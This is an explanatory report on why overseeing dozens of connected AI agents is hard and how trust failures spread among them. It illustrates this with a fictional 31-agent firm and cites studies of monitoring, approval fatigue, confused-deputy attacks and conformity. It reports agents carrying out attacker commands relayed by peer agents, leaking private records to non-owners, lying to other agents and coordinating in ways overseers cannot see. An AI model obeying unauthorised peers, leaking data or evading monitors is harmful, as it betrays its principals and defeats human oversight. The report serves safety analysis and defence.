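# Visibility and the Spread of Trust Failures in Systems of Dozens of AI Agents

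## What a system of many agents is, and what trust and visibility mean in it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, works through a task in repeated steps using tools such as a web browser, a code editor or a company database. A multi-agent system is a set of two or more agents whose outputs or actions affect one another. Companies and individual developers use such systems to write software, answer support requests and run office processes, and some now run dozens of agents at once. As the number of agents grows, the people in charge find it harder to see what the system is doing, which researchers treat as a problem of visibility. The problem of trust grows too, because agents commonly act on what other agents send them, so a mistake or an attack at one agent can reach others that were working properly. To study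 both problems, researchers borrow from computer security, distributed computing and the mathematics of epidemics.

### Agents and how they pass work

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written at the Gradient Institute for the Australian government, describes an agent as a loop in which a model plans how to make progress, acts through its tools, observes the result, and starts again. The ordinary software around the model consists of a harness, which runs the loop and turns the model's text into actions, and a scaffold, which supplies tools, files and memory. Because of the loop, an agent can try something, register that it failed and try something else, which a chatbot answering a single question cannot do. One design can run as many copies. Each running copy has its own context (the text the model is working from at that moment)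 and counts as a separate agent.

In a handoff, one agent passes a task, result or request to another. The handoff can be a message in plain prose, a structured call from one program to another, or a file left where the next agent will read it. Gölles (2026) describes a small working system in *Nine AI Agents, One Human in Charge*. Each of his nine agents is a folder containing a role description, a permissions file, a board file that the agent keeps up to date, and an inbox where work arrives.

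The way one agent hands a task to another can affect whether missing information is caught. In an invented example from Reid and colleagues, a chatbot asks a booking agent, in prose, for a trip to Sydney but leaves out the departure airport and the cabin class. The booking agent fills the gaps with its usual assumptions and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. If the chatbot had used a form with named fields, the empty ones would have stopped the purchase. Agents can also influence one another through shared files, without addressing each other directly. In the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a workspace, an empty file helped keep four agents searching for a contact list that had never existed.

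The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. A coordinator, often called an orchestrator, is an agent that assigns work to other agents and collects their results. Groth (2026) explains in *Orchestrating a One-Person Software Factory* why a developer might want one. He used to be the only connection between his agents, copying a bug report from the customer-support conversation into a coding one. Since late August 2026 he has had a coordinator for each project, which builds nothing but opens a thread for each piece of work and delegates to it. This saves him the copying, but because he no longer passes the information along himself, a request can now travel from one agent to another without a person reading it.

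It is hard to say how many organisations run dozens of connected agents. When Reid and colleagues consulted industry in mid-2026, they found that organisations had plenty of agents but rarely linked them on purpose. The main exception was software development, where commercial coding tools start worker agents to handle parts of a job in parallel. Reid and colleagues also list IT help desks, incident-response systems that work across a company's infrastructure, and products such as ServiceNow's, in which a coordinator directs specialised agents across departments. Accounts from the autumn describe larger teams. Wroblewski (2026), in *Crazy Agent Scale*, reports on Intent, an open-source system for coordinating agents at large scale. Its co-creator advises organising them like a company of specialists. Koetsier (2026), in *He runs 100s of AI agents … here’s how*, interviews a software founder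 who works with hundreds. In these accounts, practitioners and vendors describe their own set-ups, which is evidence that such systems exist but little evidence of how common they are.

### Layouts, and a firm with 31 agents

An interaction graph has a point for each agent and an arrow wherever one agent's output reaches another. The graph's shape is the system's layout. Five simple layouts recur in the research, and they differ a lot in how far a message must travel.

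| Layout | Who passes work to whom | Longest route between two agents, if there are 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Star | A central agent exchanges work with all the others, which have no links among themselves | 2 handoffs |
| Tree | Each agent exchanges work with one agent above it and any number below | 4 handoffs, with three levels |
| Ring | Each agent exchanges work with two neighbours, in a closed circle | 15 handoffs |
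| One-way chain | Each agent passes its result to the next, and nothing comes back | 30 handoffs, first to last |
| Full mesh | Every agent exchanges work with every other | 1 handoff |

The example throughout is an imaginary firm that runs 31 agents in a tree, with one coordinator, five team leads under it, and five workers under each lead. The teams handle purchasing, payments, customer service, software and staff records. A purchasing worker reads a letter from a supplier and notes the supplier's new bank account. The note goes up to the purchasing lead and on to the coordinator, then down to the payments lead and on to a payments worker, which sends the money. After these four handoffs, the payments worker has a line of text from its team lead but has never had the supplier's letter in its context.

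Real layouts are rarely as simple as the chart. If the firm gives all 31 agents a shared folder that any of them can read and write, the tree becomes a full mesh for anything stored there, connecting 465 pairs of agents instead of the 30 on the chart.

### Trust, and three faults that can start the trouble

In this literature and in this report, trusting another agent means acting on its output without an independent check. The payments worker trusts its lead if it pays on the basis of that line of text. An independent check must use evidence that came by a different route, such as the original letter or a phone call to the supplier. Asking the purchasing lead to confirm would not count, because the lead has only what its worker reported.

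The firm gains from dividing work among agents only if they trust some of each other's work enough not to redo it. A trust failure occurs when an agent accepts a claim, request or identity that it should have checked or refused. Whether an agent should check or refuse something depends on what is at stake. For example, it should check an account number but need not check a font, because a wrong account number does more harm.

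According to Reid and colleagues, the basis of trust between agents depends on who governs them. Where organisations share a platform and its rules, the platform mediates trust. On the open internet, agents must verify one another or go without trust. Inside one organisation, trust rests on provenance, since the organisation set up every agent itself. The 31-agent firm is in this last position, the most favourable of the three, but provenance shows only who configured an agent, not what has happened to it since.

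Suppose the payment goes to the wrong account. The purchasing worker may have made an honest error, misreading a digit. Or the worker may be compromised, meaning that an attacker directs or has altered its behaviour, and it reported the attacker's account number as the supplier's. Or all 31 agents may be sound, and an impostor sent a message under the purchasing lead's name.

These cases look alike to the agent receiving the message. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) assumes that reliable agents cannot distinguish faulty agents, which follow the rules but get things wrong, from adversarial ones, which may do anything, including telling different neighbours different things. The difference matters because a faulty agent may correct itself after another round of discussion, whereas an adversarial one has to be cut off. Neither remedy works against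 an impostor, because the agent whose name it used has done nothing wrong. Stopping an impostor requires proof of who sent the message.

When the purchasing lead passes on the false account number, it becomes an affected agent, meaning one that began sound but now spreads a fault. An overseer who arrives late may find one source and several affected agents, all repeating the same number.

### Visibility as four questions

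Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, defined visibility as information about "where, why, how, and by whom" certain AI agents are used. Their definition is meant for society at large, including regulators. For a person overseeing one system, visibility means more narrowly how well that person can tell what each agent is doing, who influenced whom, on whose authority, and why. In a given system, the overseer may be able to answer some of these four questions well and others not at all.

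*What state is each agent in?* The overseer needs to know which agents are running, waiting, stuck or stopped, and what each has in its context and memory. Groth's early system showed this only coarsely, with coloured marks in the thread titles for work that was ready for his decision, needed his input or had got stuck. The overseer also needs to know about agents that other agents have started. Chan and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that no method existed for determining when an agent had created another, which makes even the number of agents uncertain.

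To trace who influenced whom, an overseer needs to know which routes a particular piece of work took, including any through shared files. An organisation chart shows only the permitted routes.

To establish on whose authority an agent acted, the overseer follows the chain from the action back to a principal. Reid and colleagues treat this separately from the question of cause, and note that the chain breaks easily. If several people's agents act through one shared account, the log records the account but not the person behind each action.

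*What caused the outcome?* This is the hardest of the four questions, because even complete records may not answer it. The decisive step can be hard to find among hundreds, and sometimes there isn't one because the harm came from many actions that were each reasonable.

In the case of the misdirected payment, the firm might know that the payments worker was running normally, that its lead gave the instruction and that the finance director had authorised supplier payments, and still not know where the account number came from.

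Agents have one advantage over human staff here, because developers can design them to record their activities automatically and in detail, as *Governing AI Agents* (2025) observes. The paper also says that agents work too fast and at too large a scale for traditional monitoring, and that their inner workings remain opaque.

### Where these ideas come from

The oldest source is fault tolerance, the part of computer science concerned with keeping a system correct while some of its components misbehave. *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980) showed that one computer sending inconsistent information can defeat any traditional scheme for three. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) recast the problem as one of generals who surround a city and must agree by messenger whether to attack, though some of them are traitors. Suppose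 there are a commander and two lieutenants. If one lieutenant receives the order "attack" and hears from the other that the order was "retreat", he cannot tell whether the commander or the other lieutenant is lying. In general, coping with *m* traitors takes at least 3*m* + 1 generals, so 31 can withstand ten. Signatures that nobody can forge remove this limit. The proof makes no assumption about why the traitors are disloyal, but an engineer who relies on the bound must argue that an eleventh failure is improbable, and that depends on whether failures are independent. If each of 31 machines has a one-in-ten chance of failing and they fail independently, the chance that eleven or more fail together is about 1 in 8,000. If they all fail at once because of one common flaw, the chance is 1 in 10. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) stated the independence assumption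 explicitly and said that, under attack, it would require different code, operating systems, passwords and administrators for each machine.

The 31-agent firm would struggle to meet those conditions. Its agents may well all run on one model, and *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) warns that agents sharing a model family or a prompt can fail identically. The guarantee for ten traitors also assumes that every general can reach every other directly, but in the firm's tree a compromised team lead stands between five workers and everyone else. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) adds that the classical model fixes the number of traitors in advance, whereas in a network of agents that number can rise as a compromise spreads.

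*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025), however, reports experiments in which language-model agents answering school mathematics problems kept their consensus with as many as six malicious members out of seven, far past the one-third limit. This is probably because each agent could check an answer by solving the problem itself. The payments worker can't check a supplier's account number this way, because the number can't be worked out by reasoning.

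Research specifically on AI agents took up visibility in 2024, when Chan and colleagues proposed three kinds of measure: identifiers that show which agent is involved in an interaction, real-time monitoring, and activity logs. They also warned that groups of agents relying on the same underlying model could share its weaknesses.

Broader research agendas followed in 2025. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) sorted failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, and named seven conditions that make them more likely. Two of these conditions bear directly on the spread of trust failures: network effects, where a small change in some agents or their connections alters the behaviour of the whole group, and the new security threats that interaction creates. In *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025)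 argued for a separate field of study because individually safe agents can form an unsafe system. They added that agents may coordinate in ways that look like ordinary traffic even to an overseer who reads every message, which limits what visibility can achieve.

Both agendas cover rival and hostile agents. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) studied the friendlier case in which one organisation controls every agent, and still found cascading errors, garbled communication and false consensus among the failures to expect. Even if each of the firm's 31 agents passed a separate test, the firm would not yet know whether the system they form is safe.

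## Why monitoring gets harder as agents are added

A person can monitor one agent by reading its log as it works, but this isn't practical with dozens. Gosmar, Coin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)*, a proposed standard for reporting agents' states, that the difficulty grows faster than the number of agents. They base this on a count of the links between agents and do not measure how well operators cope.

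Links between agents are one of five causes that make monitoring harder. The other four are more activity than anyone can read, reasoning scattered over many logs, agents that stop communicating for no visible reason, and the possibility that agents that are safe alone are unsafe together. These causes grow at different rates, so the claim may be true of only some of them.

### Links between agents

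In a full mesh, every agent can exchange work with every other, so *n* agents form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs. That gives 15 pairs for 6 agents, 190 for 20 and 1,225 for 50. Each new agent adds as many pairs as there are agents already in the system. Gosmar and colleagues regard each link as a place where one agent may be waiting for another whose state it cannot see. Each link is also another route for an overseer to check when tracing who influenced whom.

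The 31-agent firm has 465 possible pairs but only 30 links, because every agent in its tree except the coordinator has exactly one agent above it. A 32nd agent would add 31 possible pairs but only one link. The formula therefore gives the maximum number of links, and a sparse layout like this one uses far fewer.

The firm stays at 30 links only if its software blocks the other routes. Destefanis and Aste (2026), in *When Agents Coordinate*, recorded who messaged whom in teams of coding agents. Naming one agent as the coordinator in its instructions did not concentrate messages around it. In some sixteen-agent teams, agents broadcast messages to all fifteen others and had almost no lasting one-to-one exchanges, so counting only those exchanges would make the teams look sparsely connected. The recording also missed any file that an agent opened through the command line instead of the standard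 file tool.

### More actions than a reviewer can read

Suppose each of the firm's 31 agents takes 40 actions an hour, and a reviewer spends one minute reading each action, or 60 an hour. The reviewer can easily keep up with one agent, but two agents take 80 actions an hour, and a backlog begins. All 31 take 1,240 actions an hour, of which 1,180 go unread. After an eight-hour day the backlog is 9,440 actions, or about 157 hours of reading. The firm would need 21 reviewers to keep up, and each would see only a small part of the work.

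If the reviewer picks 60 actions at random, the chance of reading any particular one is just under 5%. The false account number from the earlier example passes through five agents before the money leaves, and if each handles it in one action, the reviewer has about a 22% chance of reading at least one of the five. But four of those actions look like ordinary relaying. The reviewer can spot the error only by comparing the purchasing worker's note with the supplier's letter, and the chance of picking that note is still just under 5%.

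These rates are invented, but real agents also write faster than people read. Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, cite measurements of coding agents producing 34 to 47 tokens (word fragments) a second, while an adult reading silently takes in about five. An agent writing without pause therefore produces text six to nine times as fast as one person reads it. Long and colleagues also interviewed 14 developers at their own research organisation who regularly run several coding agents at once. The developers most commonly ran three, and none reported more than eight except one who sent small, separate jobs to 20 agents in the cloud. All 14 described supervising the agents as a burden.

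Most firms do not need a person to read everything and can limit what reaches the reviewer, but the reviewer may still misjudge what does arrive. Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system suggests even when it is wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched 12 employees of a large technology company supervise an agent that browses the web. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and ten of the twelve completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. In another task, a participant read in the log that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, although the cart held two. The samples are small. Each run involved a single agent, so the number of agents did not cause these mistakes, but adding agents gives people more chances to make them.

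Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who must keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. That figure alone does not show carelessness, since most of the requests are probably for harmless commands. Better evidence comes from an Anthropic trial with dangerous commands, in which people blocked only 143 of 1,053, according to the website Hyrax. The share they blocked fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. This account is second-hand, and Anthropic was making the case for an automatic alternative. Fatigue could explain the fall within a session, but not why people missed about five in six dangerous commands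 at the start.

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who tires in this way. The reviewer is perfectly reliable up to a set capacity, after which reliability falls by two percentage points with each request, down to a floor of 20%. With a capacity of 50 requests, the reviewer catches half of the dangerous actions at the 75th request and one in five from the 90th onward. At 60 requests an hour, the firm's reviewer would reach the floor after an hour and a half.

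In Turan's simulation of 125 actions, 39% of the dangerous ones got through when this reviewer had to check every action. When the reviewer checked only the 72% of actions that an automatic check had scored as riskiest, 22% of the dangerous ones got through, including those that skipped review. The simulation shows that asking a person to approve more actions can make a system less safe, but the result depends on an assumed fatigue curve that nobody has fitted to real reviewers of agents.

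Reid and colleagues call the resulting failure "oversight saturation", which occurs when agents act faster and at greater scale than the people responsible for them can scrutinise. It can begin long before anything visibly goes wrong, because approvals still arrive on time. It may also worsen over months. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue from older research on automation that people who hand over a task gradually lose the skills they need to judge it. If so, the firm's reviewer would be least able to step in after a long period without incident.

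### Readable logs and scattered reasoning

Even if the firm hires enough reviewers to read everything, the record of the misdirected payment is spread across five logs. The purchasing worker's log contains the supplier's letter and the worker's note of the new account. The logs of the purchasing lead, the coordinator and the payments lead each show a message received and a message sent. The payments worker's log shows an instruction and a transfer. Each log is clear, and each step is a sensible response to what the agent received. To find the error, someone has to put the logs in order, match the account number across them and go back to the letter.

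Reid and colleagues call this failure oversight illegibility. The planning and deliberation behind a decision are spread across several agents' contexts, and no single log records the whole process, so an overseer can understand every agent and still not understand what the system did.

Some of the chain may not be in any log. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, point out that agents working separately must compress what they know into messages, which loses some of it. If the purchasing worker found a digit hard to read but passed on only the number, the doubt stayed in the worker's own context, and perhaps was never written down. Many agents write out their reasoning as they work. Reid and colleagues consider this one of the best tools available for understanding an agent's decisions, but warn that the written reasoning does not always match the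 strategy the model acts on.

A summary of all five logs would be quicker to read, but it might leave out the misread digit, the one flaw in how the firm's agents went about their tasks. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran into this problem with a single agent. A list of steps detailed enough to reveal errors overwhelmed people, while an overview of the process could hide mistakes in carrying it out. Participants who wrongly accepted an answer often justified doing so by saying that the agent's process was reasonable.

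### What silence can mean

The payments worker has sent nothing for twenty minutes. It may have crashed, have no work, or be waiting for its team lead or for a person to approve a payment. The company that supplies its model may also be limiting its requests. These all look the same from outside. Gosmar and colleagues note that other agents keep calling a stuck agent because they can't tell that it is stuck.

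A gap in the monitoring records is also hard to interpret. Monitoring software often keeps only a sample of events, so a missing entry may mean that nothing happened, that the software discarded the entry, or that the agent has stopped running. Regular status signals reduce this ambiguity, but a compromised agent may stop communicating or continue communicating with the other agents as normal.

The developers Long and colleagues interviewed had trouble monitoring even a few agents. They would return to a window and find that the agent had been waiting for an answer to a question they had never seen. The signals they most consistently missed were errors and requests for clarification, which needed immediate attention.

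In a connected system, one silent agent can also make others go silent. If the coordinator is waiting for the payments lead, which is waiting for a worker that has crashed, the overseer sees three quiet agents. Only the worker has a fault, so restarting the coordinator would not help.

Agents can also remain regularly active while their work gets worse. *ADE-PRF* (Liu, 2026) describes agents that kept answering promptly, with normal readings on the usual technical measures, while the quality of their output declined. This is a company's own paper about six agent set-ups over 15 days, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens. Still, the usual measures record whether a program is running and how fast it responds, so they would not reveal a wrong account number.

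### Why safe agents can form an unsafe system

The firm cannot, in general, replace this monitoring with thorough tests of each agent before deployment, as *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves. Two agents that cannot reach a forbidden outcome separately may be able to reach it together if it requires two capabilities at once. At the firm, one agent might be able to change a supplier's bank details but not make payments, while another can pay suppliers but only at the details on file. Together they could divert money, though neither could do so alone. A map of links between pairs does not reveal this danger, because it comes from combining the two capabilities.

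*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) reaches the same conclusion by constructing two families of agents. Each agent is safe alone, but a pair with one agent from each family is unsafe exactly when the two match. Both proofs show that unsafe combinations of safe agents exist, but not that such combinations are common.

Destefanis and Aste found an ordinary failure with the same structure. They gave teams of agents an eight-step invoice calculation. When two or four agents shared the steps, nine runs in ten succeeded. When eight agents had one step each, all ten runs failed between the same two steps because the agents never settled whether to round the figures at each step or once at the end, though they discussed it in every run. This accuracy error harmed nobody, but it arose between agents, so testing either one alone would probably have missed it.

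*Worse Together* (2026) reports that giving each user a separate agent can itself create coordination problems that matter for safety, because the agents compete for shared resources and may have conflicting instructions. Anderson points out in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that monitors checking one agent at a time can miss a harm divided among several agents.

Reid and colleagues call the difference between the two kinds of test the agent-system evaluation gap. They recommend testing the assembled system in the configuration the firm will use, and over many rounds, because some failures take time to develop. Few developers seem to do this. In August 2026, Anderson reviewed the safety documents that AI companies publish with their models and found almost no evaluations of agents in groups.

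Cost is one likely reason. Mitchell and colleagues observe that comprehensive testing is already too expensive for most organisations with only one agent, because the agent can take so many sequences of steps. Adding agents multiplies the possibilities. Suppose a tester checks only whether each agent has accepted the false account number. Two agents have four possible combinations, three have eight, and 31 have 2³¹, or about 2.1 billion, which would take 68 years to test at one per second.

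*Pandora's Toolbox* states the problem in general form by treating a system of agents as one bigger agent. In the paper's model, a check that takes at most *N* steps for one agent may take up to *Nⁿ* steps for *n* agents in the worst case. It may take fewer because many combinations are equivalent and the firm's tree rules out others. For example, a payments worker can hardly receive the purchasing team's number before its own lead does. A tester can also sample combinations, but this leaves most of them untried and makes an unsafe pair of the matching kind easy to miss.

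### Whether the difficulty outruns the number of agents

As a rough test of the claim, suppose the firm doubles to 62 agents, with the 31 new agents forming a fourth level of the tree, under workers in all five teams.

| What the overseer faces | 31 agents | 62 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Possible pairs of agents | 465 | 1,891 |
| Links in the tree | 30 | 61 |
| Actions an hour, at 40 per agent | 1,240 | 2,480 |
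| Handoffs on the longest route through the tree | 4 | 6 |
| Agents that may go quiet | 31 | 62 |
| Combinations, with two conditions per agent | about 2.1 billion | about 4.6 billion billion |

Doubling the number of agents roughly quadruples the possible links between them, but only roughly doubles the links in a tree. Measured message traffic falls somewhere between the two. Destefanis and Aste found that messages grew almost with the square of team size up to eight agents, then leveled off between eight and sixteen on the one task they tested with sixteen.

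Doubling the number of agents only doubles the volume of activity, provided each agent keeps to 40 actions an hour. Activity would grow faster if agents in larger teams spent more of their time interacting. Kim and colleagues found that the number of reasoning turns rose roughly with the number of agents to the power 1.7, but they fitted that curve across different layouts, so it does not isolate the effect of adding agents. The number of unread actions can grow faster than the total because the reviewer can read only a fixed number an hour. Going from two agents to four raises it from 20 an hour to 100, a fivefold increase. At the firm's size, it grows almost exactly in proportion to the number of agents.

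When reasoning is scattered across agents, how quickly it becomes harder to trace depends on how the agents are connected. In the tree, the longest chain behind a payment grows by half when the number of agents doubles, so the work of tracing it grows more slowly than the number of agents. In a one-way chain, the work would grow roughly in proportion to the number of agents. It could grow faster than that in a mesh where agents repeatedly revise each other's work, because the reviewer would have to follow exchanges between many pairs.

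The work of noticing that an agent has gone silent grows in proportion to the number of agents if the overseer can check each one directly. If the overseer has to work out from the traffic which agent is waiting for which, the work depends on the number of links, and in a mesh it can grow faster than the number of agents.

Testing supports the claim most clearly, since adding one agent doubles the number of combinations even in this simplest version. A sparse layout can rule out some combinations, and it limits the number of links and the length of the chains. But it does not reduce the volume of work for the reviewer, who had already fallen behind when the second agent was added.

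## Why agents accept what other agents tell them

The firm's reviewer cannot read everything, so the agents have to check one another. Any of the four agents that received the wrong account number could have asked for the supplier's letter. Agents often fail to ask, but they do so for several separate reasons, and a remedy for one reason may do nothing about the others.

### Instructions and information in the same text

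Developers train language models to follow instructions, mostly in conversations with a single user who is entitled to give them. An agent in a team receives text from many sources, but its model processes it all as one sequence of words.

Suppose the purchasing lead's message reads: "The supplier has changed banks, new number below. Please use it for Friday's payment." The first sentence is a claim that somebody could check. The second is an instruction, which only someone with authority over payments should give. The format doesn't separate the two, and a payments worker that follows the instruction has also accepted the claim. A form like the one in the travel-booking example would help if it had a compulsory field for the supplier's letter, but it wouldn't stop someone from entering a wrong number.

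Models that learned caution from conversations with people may also be less cautious with software. El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026), in *The Interlocutor Effect*, gave four older models private records and a policy for handling them, then varied who would receive the answer. In plain text, the models leaked private data in 83% of cases when the recipient was a person and 95% when it was an AI agent. The difference almost disappeared when the models had to answer in a structured data format. The rates are high because many requests were designed to extract data. The effect did not hold up in a follow-up test on Llama 3.3. GPT-4o also became less cautious when the recipient was described as a human engineer, so the technical setting may matter as much as the recipient being an agent.

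### The confused deputy

In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that uses its own access on behalf of someone who lacks that access. At the firm, it could happen like this:

1. A customer demands a refund for an order that never existed. The customer-service worker that reads the message has no access to the bank.
2. The worker passes the refund request to its team lead, which forwards it to the coordinator, which sends it down to the payments team.
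3. A payments worker, which does have access, instructs the bank to pay.
4. The bank's software checks whether the payments worker may make payments. It may, so the money leaves.

The bank's check worked correctly, but nobody checked whether a person with authority over refunds had approved this one. The payments worker assumed somebody had because the request had arrived. Three agents had relayed the request by then, which made it look more official.

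The problem is older than AI, but Reid and colleagues consider language models especially prone to it because developers generally do not train them to question the authority behind a prompt. They also describe a variant in which an agent without access starts a new agent that has it. They mainly recommend checking authority again at every sensitive action, along with narrowing permissions at each handoff.

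*Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports a live test of the same weakness, with people making the requests. The agents each had an owner but carried out most of what other people asked, and in one case disclosed 124 email records. They refused only requests that looked openly suspicious, such as one to transfer their configuration files. The agents seem to have judged a request by how harmful it looked, which is a poor guide to whether the person had the right to make it, because an unauthorised refund, for example, looks like any other refund.

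### Requests from users and requests from peers

If agents trust their peers too much, a model should obey a harmful request more often when it comes from another agent than from a user. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 18 models, using commands that would give an attacker control of a computer. Seventeen models carried out such a command when a user gave it directly, 15 when it was hidden in a document they retrieved, and all 18 when another agent passed it on.

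A single model accounts for the gap between user and peer in this result, which is often quoted as 100% against 94%. The study also counted a model as vulnerable if any one of up to 18 attempts succeeded. Over 18 attempts, a model that obeyed one time in twenty would have a 60% chance of being counted as vulnerable, so the figures don't measure how much more often a model obeys a peer than a user. The receiving agent's only job was to carry out the other agent's instructions, so that role may explain the result as well as trust in peers does.

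Ying, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured rates instead in *Delegated Misalignment*. They tested six models on 49 harmful tasks, first with a single agent and then with a coordinator that could delegate to a worker running on the same model. In a third round, the worker also had simulated tools.

| Model (year of release) | Single agent complied fully | Worker carried out its instructions fully | Worker with tools made a harmful tool call |
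|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025) | 11 | 18 | 17 |
| Qwen3-Max (2025) | 7 | 31 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025) | 15 | 38 | 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026) | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | 12 | 14 | 17 |
| Kimi-K2.5 (2026) | 12 | 10 | 8 |

*Number of tasks out of 49, from Ying and colleagues.*

The middle column may overstate the harm, because it includes tasks in which the coordinator had rewritten the request to make it safe. GPT-5's coordinator passed on a clearly harmful request only once, yet its worker scored 18. Ying and colleagues conclude that the rewriting was often incomplete, and the 17 harmful tool calls support that conclusion. Unlike the single agents, the coordinators were also under pressure to deliver. Without that pressure, DeepSeek's count fell from 38 to 23, still well above the 15 for a single agent.

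All three models released in 2025 show the gap. Of the three from 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6 became much safer in a team, Kimi barely changed, and Gemini got slightly worse, especially with tools. That is some sign of improvement, but the models come from different developers, and three models are too few to establish a trend.

A larger comparison suggests the opposite. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) sent 24 models pairs of nearly identical requests for help in gaining power or taking it from others. In only one request of each pair, the user claimed to be an AI agent. That claim roughly doubled the odds of a refusal, and the effect was larger in more capable models. However, these were single messages to models without tools, and the agent was openly asking for a shift in power.

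The two results are compatible if rank matters more than whether the sender is an AI. In PowerBench, the agent asking for help is a stranger, whereas the coordinator in the delegation study is the worker's superior. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) supports this reading. It found that lower-status agents were more likely to comply with unsafe requests from higher-status agents than the reverse. If this reading is right, the firm's workers are most vulnerable to harmful requests from their own team leads. None of these studies tested 2026 models with the same harmful request from a user and from a peer, keeping the tools and role the same, so the size of any remaining gap in compliance is uncertain.

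### Agreement as weak evidence

Agents also tend to accept what most other agents say. In 1951 the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people easy questions after everyone else in the room had given the same wrong answer, and they gave the group's answer about 32% of the time. Language models do something similar, which researchers call conformity bias. According to Reid and colleagues, it probably comes from training models to be agreeable to users, which leads them to defer to the apparent majority in a group.

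*A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found conformity in every model it tested. The models mostly moved towards answers close to their own and hardly at all towards distant ones. Ten other participants had no more influence than five, and in many cases less. If the same holds for office work, only a few agents need to repeat a plausible mistake for others to accept it. It also matters who those agents are, according to *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), which showed models the same wrong answer from seven peers.

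At the firm, the account number may appear in messages from the purchasing lead, the coordinator and the payments lead. All three messages trace back to a single reading of one letter, though they look like separate confirmations. In a live network, a repeated claim can even return to the agent that first made it and appear to corroborate it.

Hiding the agents' answers from one another until each has committed to its own removes the social pressure, but agents can still make the same mistake independently. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied how often that happens in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, counting only cases where two models were both wrong. Two models guessing at random among the three wrong options would pick the same one a third of the time, but the actual rate was 60%. On a second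 set of 12,032 questions, most with ten options, pairs drawn from 349 models picked the same wrong answer 42% of the time, against 13% by chance.

This weakens any check that relies on disagreement. If a worker and its checker both get a question in the first set wrong and choose at random among the wrong answers, they disagree two times in three, revealing an error. At the measured rate, they disagree only two times in five. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies, so using two of the best models does not guarantee that their errors are independent. When models judged other models' answers, they tended to overrate models less accurate than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have given it too.

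Real tasks may not have a fixed list of tempting wrong answers, as exam questions do. How often models share wrong answers also varies a great deal from pair to pair. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when at least one is wrong. For four example pairs answering graduate-level science questions, this rate ranged from 2% to 47%. A firm could therefore measure this overlap before choosing a checker.

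If all 31 of the firm's agents run on one model, a second agent that reads the supplier's letter may misread the same smudged digit. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a harmless example of this similarity. When 30 agents on one model started building a game at the same moment, 18 of them independently gave their working copy of the code the same name. Mixing models helps, but not reliably. The AI Village agents that searched for a non-existent contact list came from several companies.

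### When to doubt a lone report

It might seem enough to make agents more suspicious. Two tests that Anthropic published in August 2026 show why this can backfire.

In the first, a listener agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a world it could not see. It relied on four scripted scouts, which reported on overlapping parts of that world. One scout lied at a fixed rate about things that mattered to the decision, and nobody told the listener that any source might be unreliable. An attentive listener could still find the liar, because its reports eventually contradicted those of the honest scouts. As the lies became more frequent, Claude Mythos 5 kept choosing the right route about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62%. In general, newer models came closer to the performance of a perfect lie detector.

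The second test, which psychologists call a hidden profile, rewards the opposite behaviour. Four agents discussed a choice between two options, such as two job candidates, and then voted. The facts they all knew favoured the worse option, but individual members held facts that showed the other was better. The group could choose well only if an informed member spoke up and the others believed it over the apparent consensus. Groups of Mythos 5 agents succeeded in about 85% of 400 episodes. Groups running on the other models succeeded in between 17% and 36%, below the 50% expected from chance, although a single agent with all the facts was right almost every time.

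If three sources agree and a fourth disagrees, the listener in the scout test should discount the fourth because it is probably lying. In the hidden profile, the fourth may be the only one that knows the decisive fact, so discounting it could be a mistake. An agent that was more suspicious in general would reject more lies from lone sources, but also more true warnings.

An agent needs to consider what the other sources could have known. The honest scouts' contradiction was real evidence against the liar because they had seen some of the same things. The uninformed members of the group had never seen the decisive fact, so their disagreement was no evidence against it. Similarly, only the firm's purchasing worker has read the supplier's letter, so disagreement from the other agents would not be evidence against its report. If the payments team distrusted every lone report of new bank details,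 it would block the false number and every genuine change as well, so it needs an independent check to tell them apart.

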